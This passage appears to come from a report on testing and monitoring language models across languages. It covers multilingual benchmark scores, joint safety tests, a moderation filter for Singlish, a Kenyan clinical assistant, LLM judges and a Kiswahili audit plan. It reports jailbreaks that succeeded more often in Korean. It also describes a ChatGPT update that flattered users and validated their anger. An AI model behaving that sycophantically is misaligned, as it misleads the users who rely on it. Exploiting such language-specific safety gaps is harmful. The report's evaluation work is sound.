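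In Ekpeye, Idoma, Isoko and Urhobo, all Nigerian languages, the weakness seems to lie in handling the language itself. The organisers used Gemini models to draft the translations, and native speakers had to change an average of 274 characters per question in Ekpeye, compared with 25 across all languages. Idoma and Urhobo needed the most correction after Ekpeye.

The Isoko row suggests that these comparisons can mislead. A model is unlikely to know Isoko customs twice as well as it knows the language, so the local questions were probably easier. Each score is also based on only about 100 questions. A score of 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so a model may serve two languages equally well even if their scores differ by eight points.

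Models can score low even in widely spoken languages. Sundanese has more than 30 million speakers in Indonesia, and the best model scored 70% on its local questions. There is no translated question set in Sundanese, so we can't tell from this score whether the model struggled with the language or with the culture.

### The institutes' joint safety tests

Singapore's AI Safety Institute led the early 2025 exercise and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (wording a request to get around a model's safeguards). People fluent in each language judged whether the responses were acceptable.

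On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Both models stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of their English results in every language. On privacy, each model was safer in its best other language than in English, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

Results were weakest on jailbreaking, where only about half of responses were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. In Korean, the reviewers found 127 attacks where the response differed in content from the English one. Of these, 98 succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

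Results for different languages are not fully comparable, because some teams translated only part of the set. The Farsi team found only 21 cases out of 496 in which the English response was acceptable and the Farsi one was not, but it had left out the jailbreaking prompts, the category with the worst results in other languages. Most results also come from a single run, and few languages had more than one or two reviewers.

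After a pilot in November 2024 and the early 2025 tests, the network ran its third exercise in July 2025. It tested two models as agents in nine languages, on tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English. That was only marginally better than in the other languages, and for some kinds of task English was worse. The agents' low pass rates overall were a bigger safety problem than the differences between languages.

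Nothing public has replaced these tests. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues looked for a later joint exercise and found none. The network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance on good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), but this is advice on how to test rather than new results. The institutes' findings therefore describe models well behind today's and can't show whether safety gaps have narrowed along with the gaps in everyday knowledge.

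*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, states that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and when it does, it covers only a few languages with plenty of data. It adds that most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 languages.

### Translated tests and local ones

Translating the same test questions into every language makes results comparable only if the questions keep their meaning. *Global PIQA* dropped six questions from every language because they proved ambiguous. One depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. It dropped two more from the Ekpeye version because Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east or west.

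A poor translation in a test can make a model look worse than it is. AfroBench covers 64 African languages but adapts many of its tasks from English, so Adan and colleagues warn that a low score may reflect either the model or the translation. Automatic checks of translation quality are a weak safeguard. In *BETA-Labeling for Multilingual Dataset Construction in Low-Resource IR*, Hasan, Rain and colleagues (2026) had small models translate Bangla literature and used a similarity measure to score how much meaning survived. One model scored 79 for translations into English and 36 for translations into Arabic. But it also scored only 39 from English into Arabic, a pair with far more data than Bangla and Arabic, so the measure may work badly on Arabic.

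Even a perfectly translated test omits any question missing from the original. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks for the agent exercise, on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Adan and colleagues found that these were the only risks defined from an African context in the three multilingual safety projects they examined. Singapore's institute still ran the tasks and set the scoring rules.

Questions that local people write can cover such risks, along with food, holidays and household habits. But scores are hard to compare, since one team's questions may be harder than another's. The questions also reflect the people who wrote them. *Global PIQA*'s contributors were mostly language researchers, whose idea of common knowledge may differ from a farmer's, and the organisers describe the questions as snapshots that don't represent whole cultures.

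Using both kinds of test can distinguish a model that cannot read Lingala from one that reads it but knows little about Congolese life. Small samples make this distinction unreliable. Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation* reports that researchers at Cohere and Google warn that many multilingual tests use fewer than 500 prompts per language and rarely check whether a difference could be due to chance.

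### Moderation in Singapore

Singaporeans often write in Singlish, which mixes English with Chinese, Malay and local slang. A filter trained on standard English can miss abuse written in Singlish. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that the Singapore government uses to screen users' messages to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. The filter uses an existing OpenAI model to convert each text into numbers, and the researchers trained only a small classifier that takes those numbers as input.

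The LionGuard 2 classifier had an F1 score of 88.1 on a test of Singlish, while the best commercial filter scored 69.6 and OpenAI's moderation tool scored 64.0. Most of LionGuard 2's success came from local data. The classifier averaged 80.3 when trained only on comments from Singaporean forums, 45.3 when trained only on public English data, and 81.5 when trained on both.

The comparison somewhat favours LionGuard 2, because the team used its own categories of harm to sort every filter's output, and rival products were built around different ones. But the gap between the two sources of training data doesn't depend on the rival products.

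LionGuard 2 did well in Singlish but less well in Tamil, one of Singapore's four official languages. It scored 66.6 in Tamil, while Google's filter scored 73.4 and OpenAI's scored 7.4. The team had tried adding comments translated into Tamil by a language model, but this made the results worse. They suspect that the translations lost the abusive meaning or got the context wrong. Someone who tested only in Singlish would have greatly overestimated the protection Tamil speakers got.

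### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Benchmarks cannot show what happens when a doctor or nurse can overrule the model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied this at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had access to AI Consult, which uses an OpenAI model to check the record during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. Others worked without it. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians rated a sample of them for errors.

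Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study found no statistically significant difference in how many patients later reported that they were not feeling better. The reduction in errors is direct evidence that a general-purpose model can be useful far from where its developers work, and it is stronger evidence than a high score on a translated medical exam.

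The study's error rates describe the clinician and the tool together, so they don't measure how often the model was wrong about Kenya. A clinician who knows that chloroquine no longer works there can ignore a bad suggestion, but a patient who consults a chatbot alone has no clinician to catch the mistake. Kenyan clinicians also usually write their notes in English, so the study provides little evidence about how well the model handles Kiswahili. OpenAI helped run the study and had an interest in the result.

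### Languages that nobody has measured

All these figures leave out most of the world's languages. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 by counting the text collections, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translations available for each. Nearly three quarters scored below 10, and more than half of those scored zero. The broadest model in their survey covers 1,849 languages. The broadest of the nine tests they counted covers 204 and measures only translation.

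The count exaggerates the problem in one respect, because many of these languages have few speakers, most of whom also use a larger language. But the measured languages are not a random sample. *Global PIQA* could include a language only if the organisers found researchers who spoke it, and such languages probably have more text online. An average of 90% across the tested languages is therefore likely to be too optimistic for the others, just as biopsy records make a cancer model look more accurate than it is.

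Switching to a larger language only partly solves the problem. A Kenyan who switches from Kiswahili to English to ask about malaria will probably be understood better. But unless the user mentions Kenya, the question now looks like one from London or Port-au-Prince, and the best clue to which answer is safe is gone.

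## Monitoring a general-purpose model across languages

When a chatbot gives a Kenyan the wrong malaria advice, the model's provider has a record of the question and the reply. The deployer, the organisation that built the model into its own service, may have one too. Usually neither knows that the advice was wrong. They can look for signs of errors in grades from other models, comparisons between languages and the behaviour of users, but most of these signs are weaker in languages with little text and few users, where they are needed most.

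### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades another model's answers against a set of criteria. It costs far less than a human expert, so a deployer can use it on every conversation. But if the judge and the model are both weak in a language, the judge may miss the model's errors. In the safety institutes' joint tests, for example, the automatic judge accepted the problematic Farsi answers.

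Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models correct answers to grade in 25 languages. The tasks included reading comprehension, mathematics and summaries. The answers had the same content in every language, so a reliable judge would have given each one the same verdict throughout. Fu and Liu measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

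κ = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e).

P_o is how often the verdicts on an answer match between two languages. P_e is how often they would match if the judge assigned verdicts at random in the same proportions. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3. The results they list for each model and task average lower, at about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Agreement was worst in low-resource languages, which have little text or annotated data. On mathematics, one judge's agreement between English and Telugu was 0.002.

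Kappa can be low even when verdicts rarely differ. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in the reading test, so 95.4% of its verdicts would match by chance. Its kappa of 0.14 implies that 96.1% matched. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but its verdicts matched only about 79% of the time. It accepted 65.6% of the summaries, so fewer of its verdicts would match by chance. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, also warn that kappa falls towards zero when nearly all the answers are good.

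Kappa is still informative for monitoring because a monitor relies on rejections. GPT-3.5's rejections of reading answers were all false alarms, and when it rejected an answer in one language, it rejected the same answer in another language only about 16% of the time.

The more serious limitation is that Fu and Liu's test contained no wrong answers, so it cannot show how many errors a judge would catch. Mehrabi and colleagues came closer to measuring that by comparing four judges' grades with human grades for 12,565 machine translations involving African languages. The correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.46, depending on the judge and its instructions. Human graders also disagree with each other, so even a perfect judge would not reach 1, but correlations this low make a judge's grade for any single translation unreliable.

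The judge's instructions can also change the grades. When Mehrabi and colleagues translated them from English into the language of the answers, one judge's average grade for the same answers rose by 0.83 on a five-point scale, and another's fell by 0.32. The second judge's average fell by 2.16 in Yoruba. Native speakers had checked only some of the translations, so bad translations may explain part of the change. Either way, a deployer who changes the judge or its instructions may record a fall in quality that never happened.

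Newer judges may do better, since the judges in both studies are now old and GPT-4o's kappa was usually well above GPT-3.5's. A 2025 project, M-Prometheus, trained judges for multilingual use, but Mehrabi and colleagues did not test them. Fu and Liu found that neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved consistency. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on the reading test from 0.25 to 0.32. On yes-or-no verdicts in the same test, a majority vote of three open-weight models also reached 0.32. The worst of the three scored 0.07 and the best 0.36, so voting mainly helps a deployer who does not know which judge to choose.

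A deployer can find out how good a judge is only by comparing its judgments with those of people who know the language. Researchers often skip this step. A survey, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), found 33 papers, out of 650 that mention LLM judges, that used one as an evaluator in multilingual or low-resource settings. Of these, 23 had compared the judge with human or reference labels in at least one language, two had checked only its consistency, and eight had not checked it at all, including three that used it on low-resource languages.

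Even the 23 include some weak checks. One team built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. The survey also cites a study of nine languages in which GPT-4 tended to grade higher than people when human opinions differed, especially in lower-resource languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet. A lenient judge is particularly dangerous for monitoring because it makes poor answers look normal.

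### Comparing answers across languages

A deployer can also ask the model the same question in English and in Kiswahili. If the question has one right answer and the two replies differ, at least one is wrong. Suppose the replies differ on 17% of questions, and graders find that 5% of the English replies are wrong. The Kiswahili error rate must then lie between 12% and 22%:

d − e_English ≤ e_Kiswahili ≤ d + e_English,

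where d is the share of questions on which the replies differ. The lower limit applies if the Kiswahili reply is right whenever the English one is wrong. The upper limit applies if the Kiswahili reply is wrong whenever the two differ, and also wherever the English one is wrong.

Comparing the model's Kiswahili replies with its graded English ones gives a useful range without any Kiswahili labels, but only if the English graders know the right answer for Kiswahili speakers. If the model recommends chloroquine in both languages and the grader is thinking of Haiti, where the drug still works against malaria, the comparison finds no error. A model that translates its English reply would appear consistent even if the reply didn't fit local conditions. Some replies should also differ, such as those on copyright in two countries. The method is therefore better at finding problems with language than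 problems with local knowledge. Open-ended replies also require deciding whether two long texts agree, which may mean using an LLM judge again.

Replies in the wrong language are easier to detect. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes a bug that made the company's programming tool switch languages mid-answer, in one case from English to Korean. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), a summary of an account by the AI company Anthropic, reports that a bug at the company put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies and that Anthropic later added a test for unexpected characters.

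A test for stray characters works less well if the language shares an alphabet with English, as Kiswahili does. Low-resource languages also have less text for training language-identification software. In Singapore, a reply that mixes English with Malay may be what the user wanted rather than a fault. Neither method detects a reply in perfect Kiswahili that recommends the wrong drug.

### Ratings, rephrasing and leaving

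Many chatbots let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. OpenAI concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that these ratings can favour agreeable answers. It had used them as one of the training signals for an April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more inclined to flatter users and validate their doubts or anger. Small trials had suggested that users liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

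Ratings are also scarce in small languages. Suppose users rate 1% of replies and a language has 5,000 replies a month. That gives 50 ratings. If the share of thumbs-down ratings rises from 20% to 30%, the monthly count of them rises from 10 to 15. Even if the underlying rate stayed at 20%, chance would produce 15 or more in about 6% of months. In a language with 100 times as many ratings, the same rise would be unmistakable.

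When a user rephrases a request, the model has probably misunderstood it. Users do this as part of the conversation, with no extra effort, so rephrasing produces more data than ratings do. But it doesn't reveal errors such as a clear, wrong answer about malaria, because the user has no reason to ask again.

Satisfaction ratings can rise because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 600 of a chatbot's 1,000 Kiswahili users are satisfied. If 200 of the dissatisfied users leave, satisfaction rises from 60% to 75% although the model has not changed. The provider therefore needs to track who leaves as well as who complains. When OpenAI investigated the programming tool, it related hourly user retention to the hardware, software version and other features of each request. The results gave some support to tests showing that older hardware performed slightly worse. A provider could add language to the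 same kind of analysis.

A user switching to English is a more specific warning sign, especially if they repeat the same request. It is still ambiguous, because a bilingual user may know the technical terms in English. It also misses people who speak no English, who can only leave and may be the people the model serves worst.

Reading the conversations would explain much of this, but they are private. A provider can have a model summarise conversations, group the summaries by topic and show staff only groups above a minimum size. This protects users' privacy, but it can hide languages with few conversations. If a language has 5,000 conversations spread evenly over 50 topics, each group contains 100, so a minimum of 200 would hide them all. The summarising model must also be good enough in the language to identify what went wrong.

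### Faults that users noticed first

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the causes. One bug misrouted requests, affecting 16% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another corrupted some models' output. A third, in the software that prepares a model to run on certain chips, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), one of the problems with Sonnet 4 lasted from August 5 to September 4, and users' detailed reports helped to identify the bugs.

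Anthropic's tests had not detected the decline. The company said this was partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback.

In these cases, the model did worse because the software running it broke, not because it had reached people unlike those it was tested on. They still show that a provider's tests can miss a drop in quality that users notice.

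It happened again in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to its programming tool between March 4 and April 16:

- Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning, to make the tool faster.
- A bug made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour.
- A new instruction limited the length of replies. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

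At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially implied that users were largely to blame. OpenAI also began investigating its own programming tool after complaints, though its main product figures did not support them. OpenAI found several smaller faults but no single large one.

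The people who noticed these faults used the tools heavily and could compare their results with the previous week's. A community that gets poor answers from the first day has no better results for comparison. It may also have few users, and they may complain in a language that the provider's staff cannot read. A lack of complaints from such a community is therefore weak evidence that the model works well there.

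### Which medical lessons carry over

Local validation assumes that someone can list the kinds of case the model will face and that people will keep using the version that was tested. A health ministry can list the main questions for a chatbot about malaria and childbirth, but nobody can do this for an assistant that also writes poems and gives legal advice. Local validation of a general-purpose model can therefore cover only chosen tasks. The version in use also often changes after testing. Three changes to Anthropic's programming tool in six weeks lowered its quality, and none required a new model. Deployers therefore have to retest after changes to instructions and settings as well as after model updates, but they may not know when the provider has made such changes.

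Stratified audits, which sample separately from different groups of cases, need randomly chosen cases and trustworthy labels. Sampling is technically easier than in a hospital because the questions and replies are already stored as text, but privacy is an obstacle. Conversations that users submit as complaints are a biased sample, and those from users who agree to a review may be too.

Labels are the harder problem, because most conversations have no outcome on record. A cancer that a screening model misses may later appear in the patient's file, but a user who takes the wrong drug may never return to the chatbot. Auditors have to rely on experts' opinions of the reply, and experts can disagree, as the Korean reviewers did. An audit should also grade comprehension, correctness, safety and local fit separately, because no single error rate covers all four.

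The practice of setting a separate threshold for each site carries over well to languages. A chatbot's safety filter and LLM judge each have a threshold, even though the chatbot itself has no single alert threshold as a sepsis model does. LLM judges' grades changed when Mehrabi and colleagues translated the instructions, which shows why a deployer cannot copy a threshold from English. A threshold that flags 5% of English replies might flag 1% or 30% of Yoruba replies.

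The provider of a general-purpose model already has the data to compare languages the way a registry compares sites, because conversations in every language pass through its system. As with hospitals, pooled figures would hide a problem, so the provider has to publish results by language. If 0.5% of conversations are in Kiswahili and their error rate rises from 10% to 30%, the overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. A provider has the same conflict of interest as a device maker, so an outside body would need to check the figures. That body would also need to get reviewers in each language to apply the same definition of an error, which was difficult even in the institutes' small joint tests.

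A general-purpose model should also have a named person who can stop its use, but that person needs narrower options than a full shutdown, such as closing one topic or returning to an earlier version. A hospital that switches off an X-ray model still has radiologists, but a user who loses a Kiswahili chatbot may turn to a worse one or to nobody. The person in charge also needs permission to act when the usual figures look good. After the ChatGPT update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgments, even if trials with users went well.

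### A monitoring plan for Kiswahili

Suppose Kenya's health ministry runs a chatbot that answers health questions in Kiswahili, with 20,000 conversations a month. The numbers are invented, but the sample sizes would suit a real service like this.

Before launch, nurses write 400 questions based on what patients ask them, with 100 on each of four topics: fevers, pregnancy and children, medicines, and where to get care. Two Kenyan clinicians grade the model's reply to each question, and a third settles disagreements. If 90% of replies are acceptable, the margin of error is about three percentage points overall and six for each topic.

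The team also asks the model the same questions in English, stating that the user is in Kenya. If 90% of the English replies are acceptable but only 80% of the Kiswahili ones, the problem is probably the language. If both figures are 80%, the problem is more likely a gap in medical or local knowledge. The team can also use the graded Kiswahili replies to choose an LLM judge and set its threshold.

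Even if none of the 400 replies is dangerous, the true rate could be as high as 0.75%, or 150 conversations a month. The team therefore tests known dangers directly, for example by asking about malaria treatment in 50 different ways. If every reply is safe, the model probably fails on fewer than 6% of such wordings.

Each month, the ministry flags conversations in which the judge gave a low grade, the reply was in the wrong language, or the user repeated a request or switched to English. Clinicians then review a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, with names removed, from users who have agreed to this. One month's results might look like this:

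| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Unacceptable | Conversations each one represents | Estimated unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Unflagged | 19,000 | 200 | 12 | 95 | 1,140 |

An estimated 1,540 conversations, or 7.7%, had unacceptable replies, with a margin of about three percentage points. The signals caught only 400 of these, or 26%, so the ministry should not take a low number of flags as evidence that the model is working well. A simple random sample of 300 would have been about as precise, but it would have contained about 23 unacceptable replies instead of 52, giving the team fewer examples of what is going wrong. Prediction-powered inference could also combine the judge's grades with these labels, but a weak judge would add little precision.

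After an update, the model answers the original 400 questions, and clinicians grade the new replies without knowing which version wrote them. The ministry keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train a model on them. Suppose 28 replies have become unacceptable and 12 have become acceptable, a net loss of four percentage points. If the update had made no difference overall, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. A comparison that used a different set of 400 questions for each version could easily miss a loss of this size, because one set might be harder than the other.

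A named clinician can close a topic and send its users to a nurse's telephone line. The ministry might require the clinician to do so whenever the team can reproduce a dangerous reply, and might close the whole service if the lower end of the estimated range exceeds 10%. With 300 reviews a month, the service would close only if the estimate reached about 14%, so the ministry would need more reviews or a lower limit to act sooner.

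If two clinicians each spend five minutes on each of the 300 sampled conversations, the monthly audit takes 50 hours. A language with 1,000 conversations a month would need nearly as many reviews for the same precision, and so almost 20 times as much review time per conversation held. The deployer could spread the 300 reviews over six months, but might then miss a decline for most of that time.
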